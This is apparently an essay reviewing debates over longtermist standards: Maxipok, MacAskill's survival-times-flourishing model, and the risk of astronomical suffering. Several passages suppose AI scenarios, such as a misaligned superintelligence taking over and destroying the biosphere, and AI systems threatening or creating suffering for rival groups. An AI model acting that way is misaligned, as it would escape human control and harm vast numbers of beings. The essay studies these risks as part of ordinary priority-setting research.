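The extremity of the best would also not imply Dichotomy if more than one group ends up controlling resources. Space might go to many groups in rough proportion to their power when settlement begins, and only some of them might produce valorium. If those groups hold 30% of the resources, and everything else is nearly worthless by comparison, the future is worth about 0.3. Other shares give other values from 0 to 1. People may also split their own resources between selfish and moral ends, which makes more intermediate values possible.

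Forethought's critique depends on people being able to influence these shares before settlement. If they raised the share of the valorium-producing groups from 30% to 31%, the future would be about 3.3% better, which is worth as much as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 82.7%. Nobody would call missing out on that percentage point an existential catastrophe, so this work would count for nothing under Maxipok.

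A commenter on *Against Maxipok* questioned whether division has this effect. If space goes to an enormous number of groups, the differences between them will average out, and most surviving futures will be about equally good. The priority would then be to survive until space is divided.

In a simple model of how this could happen, all groups are the same size, and each has an independent 10% chance of producing valorium. With ten groups, the share of resources that goes to valorium would typically differ from 10% by about 9 or 10 percentage points, so the future could easily be worthless or twice as good as expected. With 10,000 groups, the typical difference is about 0.3 points, so futures in which we survive would cluster tightly around a value of 0.1, with extinction at 0. This looks a lot like Dichotomy.

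But the 10% is fixed in the model. If better moral debate before settlement raised each group's chance to 11%, the whole upper cluster would move from 0.10 to 0.11. That is as good as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 88%. The commenter thinks the average would be hard to influence, and the reply depends mostly on this claim, because Dichotomy requires that no action can shift the clusters. The groups also might not be independent. If they all grew out of a few countries, or relied on the same few AI systems, early choices could affect thousands of them at once.

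### How good is Maxipok as a rule of thumb?

Even if Dichotomy is false, Maxipok may still be a good rule of thumb. One defender of Maxipok in the same discussion argued that anyone who gives it up needs a better way to find things to do.

MacAskill and Assadi propose looking for "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They suggest that the rights of digital beings, the governance of space and the institutions in place during the transition to advanced AI could all qualify. This standard covers much that Maxipok misses, but it's harder to apply. In the world-government case, we are simply told that the future will be 5% worse. Someone considering a real treaty on asteroid ownership has no such figure, and may not even know whether the treaty would make the future better or worse. The risk of a pandemic that kills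 everyone is also very uncertain, but lowering it would clearly be an improvement.

The same defender offered a weaker form of Dichotomy. In this version, most possible lock-ins that predictably lower the value of the future at all lower it by more than 90%. Those lock-ins would be existential catastrophes by the 90% standard that Greaves suggests, so anyone following Maxipok would already try to prevent them. Bostrom has similarly said that getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is an existential risk. There would still be exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't, but a rule of thumb can tolerate rare exceptions.

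If this is right, however, following Maxipok means not only keeping humanity alive but also preventing lasting dictatorships and making sure that whoever shapes the future has good values, because so many ways of surviving would be catastrophes. The weaker form of Dichotomy therefore supports Maxipok as worded better than it supports survival as a standard.

Survival is also a more practical standard because rival states can agree on it more easily than on values. Their citizens have an obvious stake in it too. MacAskill illustrated this in Tremlett's symposium with the value the US government assigns to a statistical life, about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1% risk of everyone in the country dying. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for small risks could be extended this far. Tremlett called it a yardstick for choosing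 between a department's investments.

MacAskill himself used the figure to argue for work on goals other than survival. If people care this much about staying alive, society will probably spend more on preventing catastrophes as the dangers become obvious. Hardly anyone will pay to ensure that distant galaxies are put to good use, so he expects an extra person or dollar to achieve more there. Public support makes survival easier to work on, but it also makes others more likely to do that work.

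### What has to survive

The size of the problem depends heavily on what counts as survival. The question in Tremlett's symposium defined extinction as the end of "earth-originating intelligent life", and estimates of its probability this century ranged from under 1% to about 90%.

Fin Moorhouse, who has written with MacAskill on the transition to advanced AI, gave the lowest estimate, at much less than 1%. He counted AI systems as survivors, and found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill gave 1% to 5% for a slightly different event, passing a point of no return. An example would be a catastrophe this century that kills humans and most other mammals, after which no species capable of advanced technology evolves again. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, estimated about 90% without one. He expects a misaligned superintelligence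 to wipe out the biosphere, and doesn't think the AI left behind would be alive in the relevant sense or matter morally.

This gap comes partly from different forecasts, since Colbourn thinks takeover is much more likely than the others do, and partly from different views on whether AI successors would be conscious and count as survivors. MacAskill thinks that if AI takes over, there is at least an 80% chance that many AI systems will be conscious. Someone who shared Colbourn's forecast, but accepted MacAskill's 80% and counted any conscious successor as survival, would lower the estimate from 90% to 18%. Tremlett said he had never meant to count a world of non-conscious AI systems without humans as survival, so the definition in the question was looser than he intended.

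Colbourn doubted that AI would be conscious because it shares no biology or evolutionary history with us. Moorhouse replied that the octopus seems to be conscious, even though its last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once, or that worm was already conscious, in which case a very basic nervous system is enough. Colbourn granted the point but still thought conscious AI unlikely. The octopus example weakens the argument from ancestry, but it leaves open whether consciousness needs a living body. Another participant argued that developers would have reason to build systems without consciousness, because such systems would be simpler and more useful.

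For people who count AI successors as survival, engineered pandemics become the main danger. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested that a pandemic that killed every human might be the key scenario for the end of intelligent life on Earth. He finds it plausible that humanity's cumulative technological culture was an evolutionary accident that other species would be very unlikely to repeat. MacAskill is more optimistic that another technological species would evolve, but puts the chance no higher than 90%.

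The definition also affects which work counts as protecting survival. Some people favour survival because they expect everything short of extinction, even world wars and global dictatorships, to have no lasting effect. Forethought points out that this view supports maximising the probability that some civilisation originating with humans survives. That rule is narrower than Maxipok, which also covers catastrophes that humanity survives. A civilisation of machines would satisfy the narrower rule even if it had killed every human, so work on AI alignment, the top priority in Ord's *The Precipice*, would no longer be a priority.

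MacAskill made the same point about the symposium's question. If AI successors count as survivors, most AI safety work aims to improve the futures in which "we" survive, even when its purpose is to stop AI from killing every human. He suggested asking instead which of four aims matters most: ensuring there is a future at all, making human-controlled futures more likely, making those futures better, or making AI-controlled futures better. Alignment mainly serves the second aim, and it protects survival itself only if the AIs that would otherwise take over are not worthy successors.

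## The case for a share of attainable value as the standard

By the standard of attainable value, a future does well if it achieves a large share of the value of a best feasible future. Humanity could avoid every catastrophe this century and still achieve very little of that value. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a Forethought essay series, argues that we should expect this by default, and that improving the futures in which we survive is about as high a priority as making survival more likely.

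### Surviving multiplied by flourishing

The series relies on two quantities. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. MacAskill derives a simple relation between them in five steps.

1. Split an action's expected value into its effects before 2100 and its effects afterwards: EV = EV(near term) + EV(future). If almost everything at stake lies in the long term, the best action must be close to the best on the second part alone.
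2. Split the future by whether humanity survives this century. For now, "survives" means that nothing has locked the world into a future of zero value by 2100. The branch without survival is then worth 0 by definition, which leaves EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future, given survival).
3. Split again by whether civilisation lasts through later centuries, for something like a billion years. A civilisation that gets through this century and dies out soon afterwards achieves almost none of the available value, so that branch is also worth about 0.
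4. Assume that nobody today can change the probability of later survival. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same number, which doesn't affect their ranking, so it can go.
5. Replace "zero value" with "within 0.1 percentage points of zero". An AI takeover would rarely be worth exactly nothing, and without this step most work to prevent one would count as work on F.

The result is

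EV ≈ S × F

A forum commenter, JackM, objected to the fourth step, arguing that getting through one century isn't enough because humanity also needs a lasting reduction in risk and may be a long way from achieving it. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, replied that later risk reduces the value of raising S and the value of raising F equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He also expects that most ways of reducing later risk, such as making human decisions wiser, would look like work on F. Another commenter, Arepo, gave the counterexample of independent settlements on several planets, which might cut long-term risk enormously without making anyone wiser. If so, the model leaves out a third thing to work on.

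The model also assumes that F is positive. Awful futures enter the formula through F, by dragging the average down.

### From 1.9 to 9,801

In MacAskill's main illustration, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future has an expected value of 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.081, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088, a gain of 0.008. Raising F by one point therefore adds 8 times as much value as raising S by one point, and in general the ratio is S/F.

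He prefers to compare the effects of removing 1% of each problem. The chance of failing to survive is 20%, so removing 1% of it raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002. The shortfall in F is 90%, so removing 1% of it raises F by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. The ratio is the same for solving each problem completely. Ending all the risk would add 0.02, while making every surviving future a best feasible one would add 0.72. As Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* points out, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

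| S | F | Gain from 1 point of S | Gain from 1 point of F | Ratio | Gain from cutting 1 − S by 1% | Gain from cutting 1 − F by 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0065 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0095 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

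(The published table gives the last row's proportional gains as 0.0001 and 0.9801. Both are 100 times too large, so the ratio is still right.)

MacAskill treats 1.9 to 9,801 as the reasonable range and settles on roughly 100. The proportional ratio equals the odds of surviving divided by the odds of flourishing:

[S / (1 − S)] ÷ [F / (1 − F)]

Between the first row and the last, the odds of surviving rise about 53-fold and the odds of flourishing fall 99-fold, so both estimates contribute to the spread. The choice of measure matters just as much. In the last row, the proportional measure makes F look 99 times more important than the point-for-point measure does, because 1% of the shortfall in F is almost one percentage point, while 1% of the remaining risk is a hundredth of a point. Neither ratio measures how hard those improvements would be to make, and MacAskill thinks his argument is most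 likely to fail on this point.

The two problems are equally large when S equals F. With F at 10%, survival becomes the larger problem only if the risk exceeds 90%. But survival can also be the larger problem because F is high. Someone who gives survival even odds, and expects survivors to achieve 90% of what is possible, gets a ratio of one ninth. People who believe that solving alignment would more or less guarantee an excellent future can accept the whole model and still conclude that survival is the larger problem.

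MacAskill can cite published estimates for S. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the risk of extinction at about 4% and skilled forecasters in a survey put it at 1%, while Ord put total existential risk this century at 16%. MacAskill has no similar estimates for F, so he has to argue for a low value from what could go wrong in a world that seems to be going well.

### How one mistake could cost most of the value

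Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, or rigid ranks that depended on birth. These arrangements often didn't seem wrong at the time, even to their victims. Forethought argues that the same is true of the present. Animal farming puts tens of billions of animals a year through lives of misery, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. People with very different values agree that something has gone badly wrong, but disagree about what. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality.

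A rich and peaceful future could also contain errors this large. People in it would face many decisions that could lose most of the value in either of two opposite ways, and the right choice depends on which moral view is correct.

| Decision | One way to go wrong | The opposite way |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | People own them like software and leave them far worse off than they could be | They get the vote, soon outnumber humans, and displace human values that mattered |
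| Wellbeing | Minds feel constant bliss but lack the friendship, knowledge and autonomy that make life good | People live rich, striving lives, when only the quality of experience matters |
| Ownership of space | Whoever arrives first takes nearly everything | Everyone gets an equal share, and many people waste theirs or do harm with it |
| Settlement of space | Civilisation spreads across a cosmos it should have left alone | Humanity keeps the stars as a nature reserve when it could have filled them with good lives |
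| Moral change | The first generation able to do so locks in values it has never examined | Values drift until they have nothing to do with what is worthwhile |

Population size is another example, since a small number of very happy people could be close to ideal on one theory and miss almost all the value on another. A society might also ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. It might tolerate some suffering out of respect for autonomy when it should have given suffering far more weight. It might fill space with copies of a single excellent life, although variety matters. Forethought also includes stranger possibilities, such as mistakes about infinite value or about whether we live in a simulation. Too much worry about moral error could also do damage by making a society meddling and paranoid.

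Impatience could cause very large losses of this kind. Suppose a society discounts value by 2% for each year of delay, although a year in the distant future matters just as much as next year. It would accept a policy that adds one unit of value next year and removes half a unit from every year after 2300, because the discounted losses total less than half a unit. If civilisation lasts a million years, the policy loses about half a million units.

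Many of these mistakes would leave nobody discontented. People who are never born can't object, even if they would have been glad to exist, and a society able to engineer its children's preferences could make them content with very little. Forethought also suspects that great futures seem closer than they are, much as a pay rise seems likely to make us happy. We expect to be nearly satisfied once we have what we want, but then we get used to it and notice what is still missing.

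A long list of possible errors makes it hard to believe that wealth and freedom alone would settle all these questions. But the list doesn't show how likely each error is, and people who are confident in one moral view can ignore errors that depend on another. Whether people would deliberately seek out the right answers is a separate issue. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them.

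### Value as a product of factors

A single flaw could do this much damage if the value of a future depends on several factors multiplied together. A world of happy, free clones might then be worth little because it has so little diversity. Individual lives seem to work somewhat like this. Someone with good relationships, plenty of money and severe depression may have a life closer to the median than to the best.

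In Forethought's simplest version, a future's score is the product of N independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5 regardless of N, but the average product is 0.5ᴺ. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others scores only 0.034.

These scores have to be divided by the score of the best feasible future to give shares of its value. Forethought defines that future here as the 99.9th percentile, which scores 0.48, but its usual definition is the 99.99th percentile, which scores about 0.64. Under the usual definition, the average future would achieve about 5% of the value of the best feasible one, and only about 0.6% of futures would be mostly-great. An F of 0.05 is well within MacAskill's range, although that result depends on the assumption that nobody steers any of the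 factors.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. If all five rose and fell together, the average product would be 1/6, and about 13% of futures would be mostly-great. MacAskill acknowledged an uncomfortable implication in a reply on the forum. When success requires getting everything right at once, a single decision-maker has an advantage, because one person's good or bad judgment would affect every factor. If value also grows with resources, a real chance of a near-best future can beat a guarantee of an acceptable one, which weakens a standard argument against autocracy. He said he felt torn, and that he strongly shares the usual presumption in favour of liberal and decentralised societies.

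*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls restricting the factors to values between 0 and 1 a major mistake, since futures worse than nothing are easy to imagine. Humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe, mistreat digital minds or punish wrongdoers excessively. The omission is serious because negative values would lower the average, and if the average fell below 0, giving humanity more power would be harmful.

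The model supports a low F, but not an astronomically low one. The review also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might achieve something like 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, which would make work on flourishing astronomically more important than work on survival. But adding factors also lowers the score of the best feasible future. F falls to about 0.001 with 30 factors, then rises back to about 0.1 with 100, because even the 99.99th percentile is then tiny and a few extremely lucky futures dominate the average.

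### Which worlds get rescued, and who else might use the stars

Two further arguments suggest that survival is worth less than it seems. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) points out that the worlds we save from catastrophe may not be typical. In MacAskill's example of well-run and badly run worlds, learning that a successful intervention averted a catastrophe lowers F from 10% to 1.9%. A point of F is then worth about 42 points of S instead of 8. MacAskill sees no matching reason to think that worlds whose quality we improve are especially likely to perish.

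A commenter called Larks replied that competition between companies and countries makes AI riskier but has also driven much of human progress, so a world under one all-powerful government might be safer but turn out worse. MacAskill accepted much of the history but doubted that it is a good guide to the future. Competition has helped partly by speeding up science and economic growth, and he doesn't expect societies to differ much in these after the transition to advanced AI.

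Ben West, another commenter, said that his estimate of the risk depends mostly on technical questions, such as how hard alignment is, which have little to do with how well run the world is. MacAskill answered that we are considering only the cases where our action made the difference. In a well-run world, someone else would probably have dealt with the problem already.

That reply has some force, but the fall to 1.9% also depends on interventions being equally likely to succeed in both kinds of world, and a badly run world may be harder to save. If an intervention would avert half the catastrophes in well-run worlds but only a tenth of those in badly run ones, F falls to about 4.8%, and the rescue is worth about half of what it seemed rather than a fifth. MacAskill calls this a somewhat throwaway argument that could be important if it is right.

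The other argument concerns aliens. MacAskill thinks there is about an even chance that they would settle our part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. Extinction would then waste fewer resources than people usually suppose. Suppose aliens would otherwise use a fraction A of the resources that we would have used, that they would use them as well as we would on average, and that we would split this fraction evenly if we met. With f for the expected value of our future before allowing for aliens, and f* for the value of the best feasible one, MacAskill's formula is

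F = (f − fA/2) ÷ (f* − fA/2)

If A is 0.5 and F would otherwise be 0.1, the formula gives about 0.077. It subtracts what we would take from the aliens, but not what we would give up to them. Subtracting both gives about 0.069. F falls in either case because average aliens can make up for the loss of an average human civilisation, but not of an excellent one. The effect shrinks if they would use the resources much worse than we would.

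A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* estimated the share that other civilisations would recover at 84% or more. The figure relies on evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for as well as by what it causes. The commenter still guessed that these considerations would add a lot of complexity without changing the conclusions much.

### Can a small share be good enough?

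Thresholds of 50% and 90% of attainable value define mostly-great and near-best futures, but crossing either one adds no extra value. On Forethought's scale, moving from 10% to 20% of attainable value is as good as moving from 45% to 55%, or from 90% to 100%. The thresholds are convenient for describing futures, but the best work is the work with the highest expected value.

One objection to measuring by shares is that a tiny fraction of something vast can still be wonderful. The series accepts this. Medieval peasants imagined Cockaigne, a land with as much food as anyone could eat, and MacAskill thinks they would probably see today's rich countries as that land. Our own idea of utopia may fall just as far short of what is possible. In *Better Futures Highlight Week*, Tremlett (2026) invited Effective Altruism Forum readers to put questions to Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays.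 Moorhouse granted that talk of fractions can make such futures sound barren. A world that achieved a hundred-thousandth of what was possible could still contain far more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far.

This changes the argument's tone more than its logic. A value of 0.00001 means that getting that world for certain is exactly as good as a 1 in 100,000 chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. People who find that absurd can conclude that the world's value is much higher than 0.00001 and that whoever scored it used the wrong moral view, rather than that a tiny share is good enough. Forethought admits that its position is counterintuitive. If great futures are as hard to reach as it argues, we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful.

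### Aiming at a target one will probably miss

One reader asked Moorhouse why anyone should aim for a near-best future if, as the series suggests, we probably won't reach one. The reader compared society to a ship drifting through better and worse waters, and thought improving the ship was wiser than steering for a small island it will almost certainly miss.

Moorhouse separated two worries. The first is that maximising the chance of a great future could mean doing terrible things for a slim chance of success, such as handing all power to one group and hoping it chooses well. He found this fairly plausible, but said nobody thinks we should always maximise the chance of a great future. Asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is, like Maxipok, a rule of thumb for finding actions with high expected value. The second worry is that a long shot might really have the highest expected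 value. Moorhouse was sympathetic to this too, but replied that the action with the highest expected value isn't always the right one.

He also hopes that aiming for the best and improving on the default will usually lead to similar work. Preventing extreme concentrations of power, for example, looks good on both approaches. The reader replied with the political philosopher Gerald Gaus's point that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. MacAskill's remarks about a single decision-maker suggest that the distribution of power could be such a case, so the two approaches may sometimes lead to different work.

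Another commenter defended high aims with a story about a tennis player who could hit a basket six times out of ten. When her coach replaced the basket with a coin, she never hit the coin, but nine out of ten shots would have landed in the basket. The story works because a ball that just misses the coin is still a good shot, but if value is a product of factors, a future that gets everything right except one thing may be nearly worthless.

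Aiming high also requires knowing which actions help. JackM argued that promoting flourishing is more reliably good than promoting survival, since survival could lead to a future full of suffering. West agreed that this mattered but found it hard to apply. Giving digital minds rights, for example, might protect them from abuse, or might quickly leave humans outnumbered and powerless. He said that preventing extinction often looks like one of the most reliable things anyone can do. MacAskill conceded that any particular attempt to improve the future might turn out badly.

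His answer is to aim for "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, and to leave open for now what that future is. In such a state, many moral views could flourish, many futures would remain possible, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. Existential risk would also be very low, so anyone aiming for viatopia has reason to do much of the work that matters under the survival standard.

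## The case for avoiding awful fates as the standard

A civilisation could fill every galaxy within reach, with 99% of its people leading wonderful lives and the other 1% living in agony. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could rank this future close to the best feasible one, and it would easily count as a success by the standards of survival and attainable value. Someone who wants above all to avoid awful fates might think it worse than no future at all, because the people in agony would vastly outnumber everyone who has ever lived.

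An awful future is worse than extinction because it contains suffering on a vast scale, so whether a given future qualifies depends on the moral view. Writers on s-risks usually avoid this question by looking only at the amount of suffering. Tobias Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's, which excludes even factory farming. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, includes futures that mix suffering with happiness, however many happy people they contain.

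### Three ways to read the standard

"Avoid awful fates" could mean minimising the chance of an awful future, minimising the expected amount of suffering, or making sure that nobody has an unbearable life. These goals can differ widely, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance of painless extinction and a 75% chance of a flourishing future in which a million people still have unbearable lives. The remaining 5% is a 4% chance of an awful future with a trillion unbearable lives and a 1% chance of one with a thousand trillion. Three projects cost the same, and any reduction they make in the probability of awful futures raises the probability of the flourishing one by the same amount.

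| Project | Chance of an awful future | Expected unbearable lives | Chance that nobody has an unbearable life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of the smaller awful future | −2 points | −20 billion | No change |
| Halve the chance of the larger awful future | −0.5 points | −5 trillion | No change |
| Protect the million people in the flourishing future | No change | −750,000 | +75 points |

Each project is best under one of two readings of the standard. The first reading is to minimise the chance of an awful future. It counts only whether a future's value falls below a threshold set below zero, so it ignores how bad the awful futures are. The second is to minimise expected suffering, which takes severity into account, but very unlikely futures can then determine the choice if they contain enough suffering.

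The demand that nobody has an unbearable life focuses on the individual victim. Knutsson calls a disaster that befalls one individual, such as a serious illness, a "personal disaster", and describes an s-risk as a very large number of these. He thinks the number of victims matters, so he doesn't hold the strict version of this view. It will appeal more to people who doubt that any amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is it good to make happy people?"* calls the question of whether it can all-important for our priorities.

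Taken strictly, this standard would favour extinction over a utopia with a minuscule chance of containing one terrible life. That is hard to accept. Most of us run a small risk of a terrible fate by choosing to go on living, though accepting a risk for oneself is different from imposing it on someone else.

Painless extinction counts as a success on all three readings. In the example, unless someone carries out the third project, it is the only outcome in which nobody has an unbearable life.

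### Why facts help decide who is "downside-focused"

Lukas Gloor, who has written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls a moral view downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. An upside-focused view mainly recommends bringing about very good things. Two people with the same values can therefore fall into different categories if they disagree about what is achievable.

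Suppose a view gives a unit of suffering w times the weight of a unit of happiness, and the same effort could either prevent D units of suffering or create U units of happiness. The view is downside-focused if

w × D > U

Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally is downside-focused if suffering is easier to prevent than happiness is to create. Even someone who gives suffering 100 times the weight of happiness is upside-focused if the same effort could either create a thousand units of happiness or prevent one unit of suffering. Gloor guesses that a view clearly counts as downside-focused if it treats extreme suffering as 100 or perhaps 1,000 times as important as the best happiness. These ratios are hard to interpret because nobody has experienced the best or worst states that future technology might make possible.

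Some people are downside-focused because they see little or no value in adding happy people to the world. But they could become upside-focused if they thought people alive today had a good chance of enormously long and happy lives.

In one of Gloor's examples, there is a 10% chance that life on Earth continues forever as it is now, and a 10% chance that civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. One project would turn every Earthbound future into a paradise. Another would cut the chance of the spacefaring disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster contains a million times as much suffering as life on Earth, the second project prevents 100,000 times as much suffering in expectation. Gloor therefore advises downside-focused people to work on preventing the worst futures rather than on creating paradise. This reasoning depends on someone knowing how to achieve the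 one-point reduction.

### How awful futures could come about

Baumann groups s-risks by how they would arise. He offers his examples as informed guesses and warns that they might cover only a small fraction of the danger, because we may be unable to foresee the rest, just as nobody in the Middle Ages could have foreseen the atomic bomb.

Incidental s-risks arise when people or machines cause suffering as a by-product of pursuing another goal. Farms, for example, keep animals in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to produce meat. AI could repeat this on a far larger scale. Pain evolved partly because it helps animals learn, so AI systems might also learn more efficiently from negative signals, and a sufficiently complex learner might be able to suffer. An advanced AI might run huge numbers of simulated minds to study human psychology or predict what its rivals will do.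 People might also put sentient characters into violent games. In each case, those responsible either don't care about the suffering or aren't willing to pay for an alternative.

Agential s-risks arise when someone intends the harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. AI could multiply the damage a cruel person can do, or make a cruel ruler's power permanent. Forethought points out that a dictator with a permanent regime could make society anything from maximally good to maximally bad. War is also dangerous because one side may threaten to cause terrible suffering to make the other give in. AI systems acting for rival groups could also make such threats and carry them out.

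Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predators, and the same could be happening on a great many other planets. AI can't cause a natural s-risk, because Baumann would class the suffering as incidental if AI spread wildlife to other planets. AI could only fail to relieve natural suffering, for instance by taking control of the resources needed and having no interest in using them for that purpose. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, because nobody has found life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a vast new source of natural suffering.

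According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, efforts to reduce s-risks generally consist of researching what makes these mechanisms worse, giving advice based on that research (on the safe design of AI, for example), and helping future people to prevent s-risks themselves.

### Are such futures likely?

In the symposium that Tremlett hosted, Tyler John said that he gives s-risks low priority because he expects our descendants to spend very little of their energy on suffering, whether accidental or intentional. But even a tiny share could be enormous, since one millionth of the output of 10²² stars is the output of 10¹⁶ stars.

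A tiny share of a civilisation's energy could also decide whether the future is better than nothing. John estimates that a spacefaring civilisation would achieve only about a millionth of the value it could. If it also spent a millionth of its energy producing suffering as efficiently as an ideal civilisation would produce happiness, the suffering would cancel out that value, even for someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally. Accidental suffering would probably be far less efficient than that, which supports John's view. But the digital slaves he expects might suffer. He admits to being torn, and says that maximising pleasure leaves him fairly cold while maximising suffering sounds "pretty awful".

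A commenter on *Against Maxipok* gave another reason for optimism. If a life is worse than nothing only when the person living it would rather die, then large numbers of beings are unlikely to stay in such lives as long as they can end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering that someone creates to threaten altruists, and thought such threats were worth guarding against.

This argument only covers beings that can end their own lives, which farmed animals cannot do. The owner of a digital mind could stop it from shutting itself down, or restart it from a saved copy each time it did. Another participant in Tremlett's symposium, JackM, suggested that the futures in which people create digital minds may be the ones in which they want to use them. Even humans who could end their lives may endure terrible misery because they fear death.

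So a lot depends on whether those with power will care about beings without it. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, suspects that societies will come to agree that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when prevention is cheap enough, unless someone locks in other values first. OscarD expects factory farming to end as people become richer, and attitudes to animals to improve once hardly anyone eats them. Greater wealth would make kindness easier to afford, but incidental suffering happens when the kinder option costs more, and competition could lead people to reject that option even if the extra cost is small.

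Gloor argues that the risk deserves to be taken seriously because there are many routes to an awful future, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If ten independent routes each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10%. But he thinks futures of almost pure misery are very unlikely, because most futures with a great deal of suffering would contain happiness too.

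The probability of an awful future depends partly on how one judges mixed futures. If 99% of people are happy and 1% are in agony, giving each person in agony 100 times the weight of each happy person makes the total slightly negative (99 − 100 = −1). People who agree on every forecast could therefore disagree about whether awful futures are a remote danger or the most likely result of settling space.

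### If nobody can tell whether the future will be good

In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Nicholas Kruus (2025) considers the more basic possibility that we have no idea whether the distant future will be better or worse than nothing. He collects evidence that forecasts in many fields become unreliable within years or decades. The political scientist Philip Tetlock, for example, found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. If we are completely ignorant about the distant future, Kruus argues, we should treat every utopia as exactly as likely as a matching dystopia. The expected value of the long-term future would then be zero, and the expected loss from extinction would be the lives of people alive today.

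We can still have reason to expect more good than bad even if we can't predict the details. Most beings seek what they enjoy and avoid what hurts them, and those with any power over their own lives will probably continue to do so. Kruus replies that this may tell us little about digital minds and animals, which could make up much of the future's population. That is a reason to be less confident that good will outweigh bad, but not to set the odds at exactly even.

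To show what is at stake, Kruus adapts a published estimate of what it costs to protect humanity from biological catastrophes. A $250 billion programme reduces the risk by 1%, and its cost per life-year saved is

C ÷ (N × L × R)

where C is the programme's cost, N is the expected number of catastrophes per century, L is the number of life-years lost in each, and R is the fraction of the risk removed. If all future lives count as good, L is 10¹⁶. If only the lives of people alive today count, L is 4 × 10¹¹, so the cost should rise 25,000-fold. The costs Kruus publishes rise only about 250-fold, apparently because the calculation uses 0.99 for R instead of 0.01.

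The same slip seems to affect the paper's main reassurance. Kruus concludes that a 50.1% chance of the future being good on balance is enough for the programme to compete with the best global health charities, which save a life-year for about $100. With R at 0.01, and futures spread evenly between wholly good and wholly bad as Kruus assumes, the required chance is about 81%. In this model, doubt about whether the future will be good weakens the case for survival work much more than Kruus suggests.

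If the future population is large enough, a tiny imbalance between the odds of a good and a bad future makes the expected value hugely positive or negative. With 10¹⁸ future lives, a 50.01% chance of a good future gives an expected value equal to 10¹⁴ good lives, and a 49.99% chance makes it equally negative. Nobody can judge the odds that finely. Reducing the risk of awful futures is worthwhile whether the average future is good or bad, so the case for it doesn't depend on such a judgment. Kruus finds that under complete ignorance, only existential risks that are also s-risks remain astronomically important to reduce.

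### Why survival work may rank low or do harm

Averting extinction keeps later possibilities open, including awful ones. The survival project in the earlier worked example therefore looks slightly harmful to someone whose only aim is to make awful futures less likely. It can also look slightly harmful to someone who thinks there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad.

The effect is weaker if a catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space. Gloor estimates that this is 80% to 93% likely for large-scale biological and nuclear catastrophes, because survivors would probably rebuild. Let d be that probability, r the chance that our present civilisation leads to an awful future, and r′ the chance that a rebuilt one does. Preventing the catastrophe makes an awful future less likely only if

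r′ × d > r

If d is 80%, a rebuilt civilisation has to be more than 25% more likely than ours to end in an awful future, but if d is 93%, it has to be only about 8% more likely. Gloor thinks that a rebuilt civilisation would probably be more dangerous, for example because it might have worse values, but tentatively doubts that the difference is large enough. With margins this narrow, it is hard to be confident even whether preventing such catastrophes helps or harms.

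Unlike most other extinction risks, AI takeover probably wouldn't stop the settlement of space. Machines that didn't care about suffering might settle it instead. Gloor therefore thinks alignment work is probably good by this standard, though he is doubtful about most other work to prevent extinction.

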